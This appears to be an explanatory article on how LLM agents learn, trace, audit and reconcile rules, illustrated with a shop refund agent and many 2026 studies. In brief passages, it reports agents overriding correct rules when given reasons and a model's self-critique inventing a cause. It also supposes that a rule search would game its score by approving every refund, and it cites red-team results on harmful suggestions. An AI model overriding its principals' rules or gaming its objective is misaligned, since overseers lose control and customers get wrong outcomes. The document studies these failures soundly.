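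Models already share many of people's preferences, so matching ordinary choices is weak evidence that a constitution adds information. Findeis and colleagues reversed all the choices in a set of human comparisons, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the winner. When asked only for the better answer, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution learned from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of 65 new ones. On a larger sample, agreement was 34% without a constitution and 61% with one. The principles therefore carried information that the model would not have supplied itself. But they captured only part of the pattern, since picking the opposite of GPT-4o's usual choice would have been right about 73% of the time in the smaller test.

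Testing each principle was the most important step. Without it, performance fell on all the datasets in the comparison and was no better than guessing on the reversed ones. STaPLe keeps a principle after one good revision, without trying it on other prompts. The shop could add such a test by collecting pairs of replies, one from the agent and one from staff, and checking how often the staff's reply fits each principle better.

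A principle that passes may not be the reason for people's choices. Some of the constitutions for ordinary preferences recommended verbose or redundant answers, though the annotators probably never had that in mind. Findeis and colleagues point out that several different constitutions can fit the same data equally well. This is a drawback for learning what the annotators valued, but it makes the method useful for finding biases in the data before a model trains on them.

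### Asking people for their reasons

Asking people why they preferred an answer can narrow down the possible explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asks the user to rephrase this in English. A longer one politely points out the unfamiliar words and asks for more context. A person preferred the longer answer and wrote that the short one sounded snarky and dismissive. A model that sees only the choice, without the written reason, might well infer a principle about detail.

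Bell and colleagues turned such reasons into principles and clustered them. They then had a model summarize the five most central principles in each cluster, so a principle in the final list might not match any one person's words. Five of the final ten principles came from these reasons, and the other five came from a survey that asked people, before they used any particular model, how AI should behave.

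The researchers showed 51 people this constitution and one they had produced with an older method, Inverse Constitutional AI. For personal use, 41 preferred the new constitution. The older method's constitution was mostly about style, with entries such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer." The new one also covered false information, bias and respect.

This does not show that written reasons make better principles. Half the list came from the survey answers, which the comparison method had no access to. Those answers probably explain much of the result, because every comment that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favored the new constitution. When 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, without seeing the full lists, they had no clear preference for either set and rated the older method's principles slightly higher on fairness. People apparently valued the coverage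 of the whole list.

Coverage also affected behavior. Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 red-team prompts. The model trained on the new list made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other model. Principles drawn only from everyday preferences tend to leave out dangers that people seldom meet in ordinary use. STaPLe's shop version would have the same gap if none of the staff's replies dealt with, say, a customer who threatens self-harm.

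Reasons are easy to collect at the moment someone makes a correction. When a staff member rewrites the agent's refusal, the shop's software could ask for a one-sentence reason. The result would still be a draft. Bell and colleagues stress that their method only produces candidates, which the people affected should discuss and approve.

### Keeping whatever raises the score

It is also possible to skip explanations altogether. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, bred constitutions for groups of agents by trial and error. Six agents in two teams gathered wood, stone and gems on a small grid. Every ten turns, the game eliminated the agent that had contributed least. The score for a constitution was

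S = max(0, 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict)

with each quantity between 0 and 1. Only two agents can survive, so the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.6. A language model saw a constitution and its results and proposed changes, and the search kept the versions that scored well. After 30 iterations, the best constitution averaged 0.556. A human-written one based on being helpful, harmless and honest reached 0.249, and one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt reached 0.332.

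The winning constitution has seven rules in order of priority. The first is to deposit any needed resource immediately, and another allows agents to announce a find only if a tile holds at least two needed resources. These are instructions for particular situations, much closer to the if-then rules of the previous section than to "Empathy and Emotional Validation". Agents spent 62.2% of their actions on messages and other social moves under the human-written principles, but only 0.9% under the evolved rules. Under the human-written principles, one agent carrying wood broadcast its plans when it could have delivered the wood, citing "Be Honest" as its reason.

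The rules stay in the agents' prompts and the search doesn't change any weights, so a person can edit a rule and rerun the game. This makes the result easier to maintain than STaPLe's. But the record shows only that a set of rules scored well, and contains no reason for any particular rule.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. Claude's prompt described the game but left out the scoring formula, and Claude couldn't learn from results. The published settings also don't fit the scores. The two projects need 300 units of material in total, and gathering one unit takes a turn. With the scheduled eliminations, the agents have 180 turns between them, yet the evolved constitution supposedly brought the projects to 91% completion. Either gathering yields more than the description allows or progress is measured differently. All the constitutions ran in the same game, so their ranking may still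 be right.

Kumar and colleagues tested the rules only in the game that produced them. A shop using this approach would also have to choose a score, and the search would exploit whatever the score left out. For example, if the score measured only customer satisfaction, the search might first produce a rule to approve every refund.

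## Linking rules, triggers and evidence in a graph

The shop's records now include traces, self-critiques, staff corrections, rules and a returns policy. A graph stores each one as a node and connects the nodes with links of named types, such as "written from" or "replaces".

A list with a "source" column is enough to find where one rule came from, but a graph is more useful when the evidence turns out to be wrong. Suppose a colleague remembers approving one of the flagged refunds as a favor to a customer, so it was never a mistake. In a graph, you can follow links from the trace of that refund to its critique, to the rule someone wrote from the critique, and to any broader rule that later absorbed that one.

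The link types matter because one item can affect another without justifying it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to record what agents do, therefore distinguishes "influence" from "support". In the failed refund, the purchase date of order 4502 influenced the payment for order 4471 but did not support it. A graph whose only link type was "related to" would not show the mistake.

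Links also differ in reliability. The harness can log which step called which tool, but a person or model has to judge afterwards whether a critique fits the trace. The least reliable links are those the agent itself asserts, for instance by citing a rule. Wang and colleagues recommend recording how each link came about.

### How a correction becomes a rule

Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, build a graph for agents whose users have to repeat the same corrections in every new conversation. Their system works as follows:

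1. **Record the session.** Each step becomes a node, with links to the people, subjects and evidence involved.
2. **Find the corrections.** A program looks for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead" in the user's messages, and a language model helps where keywords are not enough.
3. **Form chains.** One person's corrections in one conversation form a chain, which ends when that person accepts the result. If a staff member asks for an apology in refusals and then asks for a shorter one, the chain yields one rule about short apologies.
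4. **Assess the tool calls.** A separate model looks for recurring errors and for calls that succeeded only on a retry. It sees no conversation, because with full traces it wrote rules about everything.
5. **Compile.** A model turns each chain or failure pattern into a direct instruction and labels it as a rule about format or content.
6. **Attach a trigger.** The model picks the point in the trace where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. For a rule about a tool, this is the node before the failing call.
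7. **Maintain the set.** The system merges duplicates, replaces a person's older rules with newer ones, and groups conflicting rules from different people so that it can choose between them later, in some cases by majority.

For order 4471, a good trigger would be step 2 of the trace, where the agent has received two orders and opened neither. A reminder to check the date of the order it is about to refund would be most useful there. But a model chooses the trigger by reading the trace, so it can misjudge the cause, as a self-critique can. Rerunning the failed task, as RIMRULE does, is a stronger check.

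The system delivers rules at two stages. Before the task starts, it gives the agent any content rule whose trigger resembles the request, along with all format rules, because a similarity search would miss those. For example, an instruction to write "USD" next to amounts has nothing in common with a question about a particular company. Between tool calls, the system compares everything the agent has seen so far with what the earlier agent had seen at each trigger, and adds the matching rules to the prompt. It would add the reminder about order 4471 when the shop's database returns several orders. If the search misses a match, the agent never gets the rule, which is another reason to keep the payment limit in a hard check.

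### How much of the gain comes from the graph

Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested five versions of the system on 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support. In each scenario, the system learns from a session about one company, and the agent then handles a request about another. The tools return preset results. GPT-4 grades the output against a list of requirements, and programs check those with a definite answer. The table shows average compliance over five runs with Claude Opus 4.7.

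| Version | All 71 scenarios | 10 scenarios on learning from tool use | Tokens added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 10% | 0% | none |
| Pieces of old conversations | 55% | 10% | 1,705 |
| The same, with annotations | 63% | 20% | 1,063 |
| Graph | 70% | 0% | 1,651 |
| Graph and assessment of tool calls | 82% | 78% | 1,641 |
| The same, with compiled rules and triggers | 95% | 90% | 159 |

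The graph scored 7 points higher than the annotated text, or about five scenarios. It helped most where the agent had to retain corrections from long or numerous conversations, raising compliance there from 37% to 82%. It did not improve learning from tool use until a model assessed the tool calls. The last version introduced direct instructions, triggers, conflict groups and new delivery points together, so nobody can tell how much of its 13-point gain came from the triggers.

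The same team built the system, the benchmark and the grading lists, which probably favors the system. On five other models, the full version still reached 93% to 97%. Vahdat and Vaezipoor also report that it never failed a scenario that the agent passed without memory, but the baseline pass rate was only 10%, so there were few such scenarios.

One variant attached a one-sentence reason to each rule. Compliance stayed the same or fell slightly on every model tested, and Vahdat and Vaezipoor observed that a model given the reason sometimes overrode the rule. This suggests that the shop should keep the reasons in the graph for its staff and send the agent only the instruction.

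### When the agent should see the evidence

Another experiment suggests the opposite. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) links each lesson to a short diagnosis of the run it came from and to that run's full trace. The agent starts a task with all the lessons and can open the linked files when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another or comes from a failed run.

Across eight sets of tasks, the agent scored 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and their sources. Of the tasks it usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with both. Reading the sources explains only part of the improvement over lessons alone, because the agent also did better in runs where it opened no source, perhaps because the prompt to check doubtful lessons made it more selective.

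The two findings about reasons are compatible if one set of rules is more reliable than the other. The rules in *Decision Context* come largely from users' explicit corrections, and the test measures whether the agent obeys them. Lee and colleagues' lessons are a model's guesses from runs marked only as successes or failures, and the test measures whether the task succeeds. An agent can use a reason to justify disobeying a correct rule, but it can also use a trace to notice that a rule is false.

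False lessons harmed the agents' performance in these experiments. Lee and colleagues had a model examine 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. The model attributed 52% of them to a lesson the agent had followed. Dixit and colleagues had only predicted that ExpeL would be vulnerable to invented causes, but here the model attributed 31 of 101 ExpeL failures to a false rule. One such rule was that a household task with a lamp is finished once the object is beside the lit lamp. The rule came from a trace that contradicted it, but the agent had no link to that trace.

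### Reflecting on facts instead of the full history

A graph can also hold the facts of the task in progress. *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) turns each observation into short statements such as (apple 1, at, sidetable 1). Before the agent acts, a model checks five times whether the proposed action fits the task, and the action goes ahead only if at least four checks pass.

Xu and Fekri compared this check with two others that used the full history or a model's summary of it. People had labeled in advance which actions were right. These are the numbers of wrong verdicts by GPT-5:

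| What the model saw | Household tasks | Online shopping | Science experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 57 | 87 | 95 |
| Summary | 52 | 89 | 89 |
| Facts from the graph | 42 | 61 | 77 |

Using the facts instead of the full history reduced errors by 19% to 30% for GPT-5 and by 29% to 36% for GPT-5-mini. Xu and Fekri also report a reliability score, (right approvals − wrong approvals) / all approvals. In household tasks, GPT-5's score rose from 0.55 to 0.71, so the share of approved actions that were right rose from about 78% to 86%. They think the facts work better because a long history distracts the model and a summary loses details.

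For the refund agent, the relevant facts before the payment would be:

```
(customer, asked to return, order 4471)
(agent, opened, order 4502)
(order 4502, days since purchase, 12)
```

No statement gives the age of order 4471, and that gap is much easier to notice here than in a long transcript. Xu and Fekri tested a check on the next action. Such facts seem likely to improve a critique written after a failure, but they did not test this. Their graph also drops a fact once a newer one replaces it, whereas an audit needs both facts and the time the old one stopped being true.

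### A minimum provenance record

The manager's rule about order 4471 needs a record that someone can still understand next year:

```
rule:          12
source trace:  order 4471, steps 2 to 4
critique:      no. 7, "without checking the purchase date"
               (rejected: the agent checked order 4502)
written by:    critique: the agent's model, prompt version 4
               rule: shop manager
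limit from:    returns policy, version 3
reviewer:      head of customer service
date:          3 March
status:        active
```

The date matters partly because a model can change under the same name, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did between March and April in Simpson and colleagues' tests. The prompt version matters because the same model may write a different rule when the instructions change. Keeping the rejected critique may prevent someone from turning it into a rule again. Possible statuses include pending, active, replaced and rejected. A replaced rule has to stay in the graph because it explains the decisions made under it.

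The system in *Who Remembers What?* (2026) also records each lesson's scope and the outcomes of the tasks behind it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) suggests requiring a general claim, such as "this tool is unreliable", to cite three concrete failures. The shop could apply this requirement to rules that a model proposes on its own.

Merging rules can destroy the record, as STaPLe's clustering did when it replaced a principle with a broader label. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) describes a safer procedure, in which a merged entry keeps all the sources of the original entries and takes the lowest trust level and earliest expiry date among them. A rule merged from a reliable correction and an unchecked critique would therefore count as unchecked.

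The shop also has to keep the original traces, because it can't repair a faulty rule from the latest wording alone. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrite its lessons from correct solutions to 33 visual puzzles, each of which it could solve at least once in ten tries without memory. Its average accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds. Since the solutions were correct, the rewriting caused the drop.

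A provenance record is also only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it. Wang and colleagues found no reports that the systems they reviewed protected their logs against later changes. This matters in a refund dispute, where the shop keeps the evidence and is also one of the parties.

### Rules that an auditor can recompute

With this record, an auditor can see who wrote a rule and what it was based on, but rerunning the model may not produce the same text. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a program derive lessons only by counting. If a robot fails three times to lift a glass cup with a force of 15 newtons and succeeds 12 times with 25, the program stores a recommendation of 25 newtons based on 15 observations. It also stores the version of the counting rule, the last supporting event and the range of events it read, so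 anyone can rerun the count and get an identical entry.

Counting cannot produce a lesson such as "move more slowly when the operator calls a cup fragile". Qin and colleagues considered using a language model for these lessons but left it out, because a model may write different lessons from the same events and nobody can inspect the rule it followed. They would first require four safeguards:

- **Signature.** Each entry names the model, the prompt version and the decoding settings, which control how the model picks its words.
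- **Human review.** The entry stays pending, and hidden from the agent, until a person approves it.
- **Closed vocabulary.** The model can write only entries of kinds that the schema already contains.
- **Comparison with counts.** If an entry contradicts a counted fact from the same events, the system flags it for review and does not replace the fact.

Qin and colleagues have not built these safeguards, and they tested the counting only on synthetic data. The comparison with counts seems the most valuable, because a signature shows who wrote a false rule but not that the rule is false, and a reviewer may approve a plausible mistake. The manager's search of old traces for mismatched order numbers is one such count. Order 4471 adds one to it but nothing to a count of refunds made without a date lookup, so it supports the manager's rule and contradicts the agent's critique. Someone still has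 to work out what to count, and a model's critiques can supply candidates.

Rules written as code can be checked in a similar way. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that first kept its lessons as prose, which it could not test against its log of past moves. A later version wrote the lessons as scripts and ran them on the log, so any mismatch revealed a faulty rule.

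### Tracing one refusal

In June, the agent refuses to refund order 5120, a toaster that the customer bought 41 days ago. The customer complains, and the manager opens the graph:

```
refusal of order 5120   had in prompt      rule 12
rule 12                 triggers at        trace 4471, step 2
rule 12                 written from       correction 7
rule 12                 takes limit from   returns policy, version 3
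correction 7            replaces           critique 7
correction 7            cites              trace 4471, steps 3 and 4
```

The manager traces the refusal to rule 12 and then to the rule's two sources. Correction 7 links to the old trace in which the agent looked up one order and refunded another, which is why the rule requires the date of the same order. The 30-day limit comes from the returns policy, which is what the customer needs to hear about. If the limit's only source had been the agent's critique, the manager would have discovered that the shop was enforcing a number the model had made up.

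The manager can also follow the links in the other direction. When the shop extends the return period to 60 days at Christmas, the manager starts from the policy and finds everything that uses its limit, including rule 12 in the prompt and, if someone has linked it, the function `may_refund` in the payment code.

### What the links leave open

The graph records that rule 12 was in the agent's prompt, but not whether the agent used it. The agent might instead have found the limit on the returns page, or refused because 30-day limits are common in its training data. The trace could look the same in all three cases.

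Unused memories are common. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 runs of a programming agent with three memory systems. Most of the memories the agent received were irrelevant, and it made no visible use of 51% to 80% of the relevant ones, depending on the system. As evidence of use, the researchers looked for an explicit reference to the memory or a specific detail that the agent could not have taken from anything else in its context. A matching action was not enough, because an agent with a memory that recommended running the tests might have run them anyway. The language model they used as a judge could not determine the effect of 30% of the memories that the agent had acted on.

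*MemoSync* (2026) applies a similar audit to a coding agent's stored rules. After each turn, a separate branch of the agent's conversation reviews the exchange and marks every rule as violated, as having shaped the work, as not applicable or as having had no visible effect. It also records whether each verdict comes from the audit or from the agent's own citations. In one example, the agent entered a charge as 12.50 dollars although a stored rule required amounts in whole cents. The shop could add such verdicts to its graph as links if it marks them as judgments. To establish that rule 12 caused the refusal, it would need an experiment, such as rerunning the case without the rule. Only a hard check makes such an experiment unnecessary. If `may_refund` blocked the payment, the log shows which line of code did so.

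## Finding and resolving conflicts as the rule set grows

Rule 12 prohibits refunds after 30 days. In July, a staff member corrects the agent for keeping a customer with a smashed vase waiting, and the shop adds rule 19, which requires immediate refunds for damaged goods. A week later, a customer reports that a kettle bought 38 days ago arrived broken. Rule 19 requires the agent to refund the customer immediately, but rule 12 prohibits the refund.

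These two rules overlap. Each gives the right result in most of the cases it covers, and they conflict only when both conditions hold, so the shop can keep both once it decides which takes precedence in those cases. Two rules contradict each other when they share a condition but give incompatible instructions, such as refusing a late return and offering store credit for it. The shop then has to remove one of them.

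A stale rule was right when someone wrote it, but the facts behind it have changed. If the shop extends its return period to 60 days over Christmas, rule 12 goes stale even if no other rule contradicts it. Comparing the rules with each other won't reveal this, so someone has to compare the rule with its source.

### Why opposite words are a poor clue

The simplest conflict detector searches for opposite words, such as "always" and "never" or "accept" and "refuse". It would miss the conflict between "check the 30-day limit" and "refund damaged goods at once", because these rules contain no opposites. They conflict only when both apply to the same order.

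Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, measured how often this kind of detector fails. They built 541 cases in which an assistant's memories of a fictional user support no single answer, because a preference depends on the situation, a habit keeps changing or two sources disagree. In one case, a written policy requires separate insurance claims, but someone has verbally allowed filing them in a batch. A program that looked for opposing words flagged only about 98 of the 541 conflicts (a recall of 0.181). Every case contains a conflict, so the test can't measure false alarms. They also wrote the cases so that no single memory revealed the conflict, and a detector might do better on bluntly worded rules.

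Language models are much better at noticing a conflict than at acting on it. On a sample of 60 cases, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, five models scored an average of 3.27 out of 4 for recognizing the conflict but only 1.54 for asking a question that would help settle it. Each case included six memories on the same subject that had no bearing on the conflict. Without them, the scores were higher, at 3.36 and 1.74. A growing rule set may well lower performance in a similar way, as more rules relate to a case without deciding it.

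A conflict can also disappear before anyone looks for it. When Yang and colleagues had four memory systems extract memories from long conversations, the systems preserved the complete conflict in 46% to 92% of cases. In the other cases, they often kept the topic but lost the context, date or source that explained the disagreement. The shop would have this problem if a model merged rules 12 and 19 into "handle refunds promptly and within policy", because the agent would still have to decide about the kettle but could no longer see the conflict in the rule.

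### What typed fields make checkable

In a fixed vocabulary, the two rules might look like this:

```
rule 12:  if days_since_purchase > 30    then refund = no
rule 19:  if item_condition = damaged    then refund = yes
```

A program can now search for a case x that meets both conditions but gets different outcomes:

C₁₂(x) and C₁₉(x) are both true, and outcome₁₂ ≠ outcome₁₉

With two fields there are only four kinds of case:

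| | Up to 30 days | More than 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | no rule applies | rule 12: no |
| Damaged | rule 19: yes | rule 12: no; rule 19: yes |

The program finds the conflict in the bottom right cell. It also finds a gap in the top left, where no rule requires the agent to refund an ordinary, on-time return.

This matters more as the set grows, because n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, which a patient manager could read in an afternoon, but 200 rules make 19,900.

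Without the fixed vocabulary, the program would treat "damaged" in one rule and "faulty" in another as unrelated. Even with the vocabulary, it can't determine which outcome the shop wants for the kettle.

### Priority, exception or a question to a person

The shop could settle the kettle case in any of these ways:

```
priority:   rule 19 goes before rule 12
exception:  rule 12 does not apply if item_condition = damaged
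            and days_since_delivery <= 90
question:   if rules 12 and 19 both apply, ask_staff
```

Ranking one rule above the other takes one line and leaves both rules unchanged. The ranking also applies to every other case where they overlap, so a customer who reports a broken kettle after three years gets an immediate refund too.

The exception can be narrower. Here it covers damage that the customer reports within 90 days of delivery, a limit the shop would have to choose. Exceptions are harder to maintain, though, because each one lengthens its rule and may later need its own exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 misapplied a law with this structure in Simpson and colleagues' tests, so a rule with several exceptions is safer written as code.

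When nobody has decided what the shop wants, the agent should ask a colleague, sending both conflicting rules and the facts of the order. The answer should then become a priority or an exception, so that the agent doesn't ask the same question about the next kettle.

A model can still act while it waits for an answer. Yang and colleagues had models choose one of six responses to a conflict before writing a reply: commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, verify, postpone or try something reversible. For the kettle, a reversible step would be to send a prepaid return label while a colleague decides about the money. Choosing a response first made Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o better at matching their advice to the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved at this but covered less of what the user needed to know, so its overall score barely changed.

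### Putting rules before remembered lessons

In *RPMS*, Yuan, Yuan and Xie (2026) tested an agent on the AlfWorld household tasks. The agent has a manual of rules that people wrote and a memory of 233 entries from its own practice runs, 157 of them lessons from failed actions. Whenever the two disagree, the agent follows the manual.

Before each action, a program selects memories from similar tasks and drops those that don't fit the current situation, such as advice that assumes the agent is holding an object when its hands are empty. It then arbitrates between the remaining memories and the rules, removing any memory whose recommended action breaks a rule. For example, one rule is that cooling an object takes a single command and the object stays in the agent's hand, so the program would remove a memory that recommends putting an apple in the fridge first. If a memory might conflict with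 a rule, but doesn't clearly break it, the program adds a warning and leaves the decision to the model.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 134 new tasks:

| What the agent had | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rules nor memory | 48 | 35.8% |
| Memory alone | 55 | 41.0% |
| Rules alone | 68 | 50.7% |
| Rules and memory, no arbitration | 64 | 47.8% |
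| Rules and memory, warnings only | 71 | 53.0% |
| Rules and memory, removal only | 74 | 55.2% |
| Rules and memory, removal and warnings | 80 | 59.7% |

The agent solved four fewer tasks when the memory was added without arbitration, and twelve more when it was added with full arbitration. This order makes sense, but the evidence for arbitration is weaker than the table suggests. Yuan and colleagues ran a significance test only on the version with warnings, not on the one that reached 59.7%. The version with warnings solved 28 tasks that the rules-only version failed, and failed 25 that the rules-only version solved, which is no real difference. If about as many tasks changed in the 59.7% version, its net gain of 12 would have a p-value of roughly 0.13, too high to rule out chance.

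Arbitration also missed some conflicts. On the 21 tasks that involve cooling something, the full system solved 10, while a version with only the rules solved 13. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to failure lessons that clashed with the rules of the environment.

The shop could adopt the same order, with the returns policy ahead of anything the agent has learned from its own mistakes. But this works only if the rules at the top are right. Yuan and colleagues warn that their system spreads an error in the manual through all its decisions, since it discards memories that contradict the manual. A guessed 30-day limit in the returns policy would do the same harm as one in a hard check.

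### When people disagree

Sometimes both sides of a conflict come from people. In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor give the example of two users who correct the same agent, one asking for revenue as "QRR" and the other as "ARR". Their system keeps both rules and chooses between them each time the agent needs one:

1. If the person making the request is one of those who disagree, the agent gets that person's rule.
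2. Otherwise, it gets the rule that more corrections support.
3. If neither rule has a majority, it gets neither.

Step 1 works well for matters of taste, such as the layout of a report, but poorly for refunds, because a customer's refund should not depend on which colleague is on duty.

Step 2 can go wrong because the number of corrections partly reflects how often a situation comes up. Suppose staff have corrected the agent nine times for refunding ordinary goods after the 30-day limit and twice for making customers with damaged goods wait. A majority vote favors the 30-day rule, so the customer with the broken kettle gets no refund, even though none of the nine corrections involved damaged goods. There were more of them because most returns are ordinary. A single colleague who corrects the agent in many conversations may also outvote several who rarely do.

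Majority votes can also be close. In the 193 cases where the right answer depended on the situation, Yang and colleagues found that a majority vote was tied in 28.0% and had a margin of at most one in 71.5%. In those cases, one more or one fewer memory could change the outcome. They also tried taking the most recent memory and always trusting the same kind of source, but these fixed procedures, like majority voting, give one answer even when the evidence supports several.

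Vahdat and Vaezipoor did not test these three steps separately, but their benchmark has two scenarios named for conflicts. In one, three earlier versions of the system reached full compliance without the procedure. In the other, even the simplest version reached full compliance by retrieving pieces of old conversations. On a scenario about a preference that changes over time, the full system scored 75%, while two earlier versions scored 100%.

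### Rules that have gone stale

A link from a rule to its source can show that the rule is out of date, but only if someone follows the link. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents follow such links.

In the main scenario, an agent advises a business and inherits six one-line memories. According to one of them, a targeted discount lost customers and should not be repeated. A later record withdraws this finding, but the memory still has the old version. The agent may open the sources of two memories, and if it opens the source of the discount memory, it also sees the later record. Then a competitor cuts its prices, which makes a discount attractive.

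Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, opened the source of the discount memory in only about one case in five. They followed the outdated ban in 77.3% of cases. The rate was 74.7% both in a repeat with new wording and in a second scenario about choosing a supplier. Agents rarely ignored the evidence once they had seen it. In the first run, all 32 agents that opened the right source on their own followed the newer record. When the experimenter replaced one of the agent's two choices with that source, the number of up-to-date decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

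The ban itself seems to have discouraged checking. When Nakayashiki removed only the ban and the bad result from the memory, agents opened the memory's source in 66.9% of cases, up from 20.1%. This is a problem for rule sets, because most rules look as settled as that ban.

Showing the date of the newest source record next to each memory did not measurably help. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the agent to first check memories limiting an action it was considering raised up-to-date decisions from 16 to all 150 in a version with three such limits. This worked partly because the outdated limit applied to the most tempting action. In another situation, the agent might use its two checks on limits that are still valid. Agents also did better with more checks, opening the right source 88.7% of the time when they had four checks for six memories.

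All of this took place in small scripted scenarios, so it doesn't show how often rules go stale in real use. A shop has an easier remedy. Its record for rule 12 lists version 3 of the returns policy, so a program can suspend the rule or alert the manager as soon as version 4 takes effect, and the agent doesn't have to choose which rules to doubt.

### Keeping the record of a rule that failed

Deleting a stale rule creates a new problem if the old conditions return, as they will for rule 12 in January. Keeping it active means that the agent applies it when it is wrong. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, a paper from an ICML workshop, propose to deactivate such rules but keep everything the system has learned about them. Their design has three layers:

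- **Rules**, each with a condition and an action. A rule that stops working becomes inactive, and the system never deletes it.
- **Evidence logs**, one per rule, which record each occasion when the system evaluated the rule, whether it helped and under what conditions. New entries go at the end, and nothing overwrites the old ones.
- **Guidance on using the rules**, which sets out which rule to prefer when several apply, and when to abstain.

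After each batch of cases, a critic model uses the actual outcomes to compare the agent's reasoning with and without the rules. A second step adds the critic's verdicts to the logs and proposes new rules. A third step uses the logs to deactivate rules with consistently bad records and update the guidance.

For rule 12, a log might look like this:

```
order 5120   toaster, undamaged, day 41   refused   upheld
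order 5207   lamp, undamaged, day 35      refused   upheld
order 5388   kettle, damaged, day 38      refused   overturned
order 5419   mirror, damaged, day 44      refused   overturned
```

The log shows that this rule was right for undamaged goods and wrong for damaged ones, so it needs an exception. A single score of two out of four would hide this pattern and make the rule look worthless. The log also preserves this information if someone later replaces the rule, whereas a score carried over to a rewritten rule would reflect results from the old wording.

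Cui and colleagues tested the design on stock forecasts. The agent looked at a chart of the past 20 days for Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google or Microsoft and predicted how the price would move over the next five. It learned from data for 2013 to 2016, and they tested it on data from 2017. In the table, the Sharpe ratio is the return relative to how much it fluctuates, and the largest loss is the largest fall from an earlier peak.

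| How the agent managed its rules | Right direction | Return per trade | Sharpe ratio | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 51.2% | 0.16% | 0.53 | 34.5% |
| Kept every rule | 46.3% | −0.08% | −0.12 | 35.2% |
| Scored rules and rewrote them in place | 51.1% | 0.14% | 0.36 | 24.4% |
| All three layers | 56.5% | 0.33% | 1.00 | 13.0% |

An agent that kept every rule did worse than one without rules. With all three layers, the agent was right 5.3 percentage points more often than without rules, and its largest loss was less than half as big.

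The test is small, however. All five stocks belong to large American technology companies, which tend to rise and fall together, so they provide much less evidence than five unrelated stocks would. The results are averages of five runs, but every run used the same year of prices, so the repeats show how much the model's answers vary, not whether the rules would work in another year. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the market was mostly rising but report no comparison with a forecaster that always predicts a rise. They also didn't test the system with one layer removed at a time, so the gain could come mainly from deactivating bad rules, with the logs and guidance adding little.

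The logs are ordinary text and grow with every case, so a shop with thousands of refunds a month would soon need a program to summarize them. The program could start by counting how often staff overturned each rule, separately for damaged and undamaged goods.

### Who writes the rules, and how many

Cui and colleagues support their argument that rules need vetting by citing an experiment on skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open during a task. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 84 professional tasks, such as analyzing flood risk, and used test programs to check whether they succeeded. Skills written and reviewed by people raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points, from 24.3% to 40.6%. Skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points across the five set-ups where both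 kinds were tested.

This is weaker evidence against self-critiques than it may seem, because the models had to write their skills before attempting the task, with no failed trace or feedback to learn from. The result shows that a model's general knowledge is a poor substitute for expertise, but it doesn't show whether rules from checked failures would help.

A later version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 87 tasks and newer models. The gain from human-written skills was almost the same, at 16.6 points, but self-written skills did much more harm than before, lowering scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points in the three set-ups that used them. Bad advice explains only part of this loss. Some skills contained confident but wrong advice, but in other cases the agent never found the skills it had written, or writing them used up effort that the task needed.

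Both versions also suggest that more instructions are not always better. In the later one, tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Li and colleagues suspect that extra skills add overhead or conflicting guidance. But each task had its own skills, and they did not vary the number of skills for the same task, so skills may just help less on the tasks that had four or more. The shop could test this by giving its agent the same refund cases with 10 rules and with 40.

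### When rewriting erases the rules

A long rule set makes it tempting to let a model tidy up by rewriting the whole text. (RIMRULE's search for the shortest description instead edits one rule at a time.) Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe how badly this can go. They watched an agent learn to use everyday apps such as email, with a model rewriting the agent's entire memory after each task. These are the figures before and after a single rewrite:

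| | Length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7 |
| After step 61 | 122 | 57.1 |
| Agent without memory | none | 63.7 |

One rewrite removed more than 99% of the text in the agent's memory, and the agent then performed worse than if it had never kept one. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. It is one case from one memory system, so it shows that sudden collapse can happen but not how often. Rewriting can also do damage gradually, as when GPT-5.4 repeatedly revised its lessons about visual puzzles.

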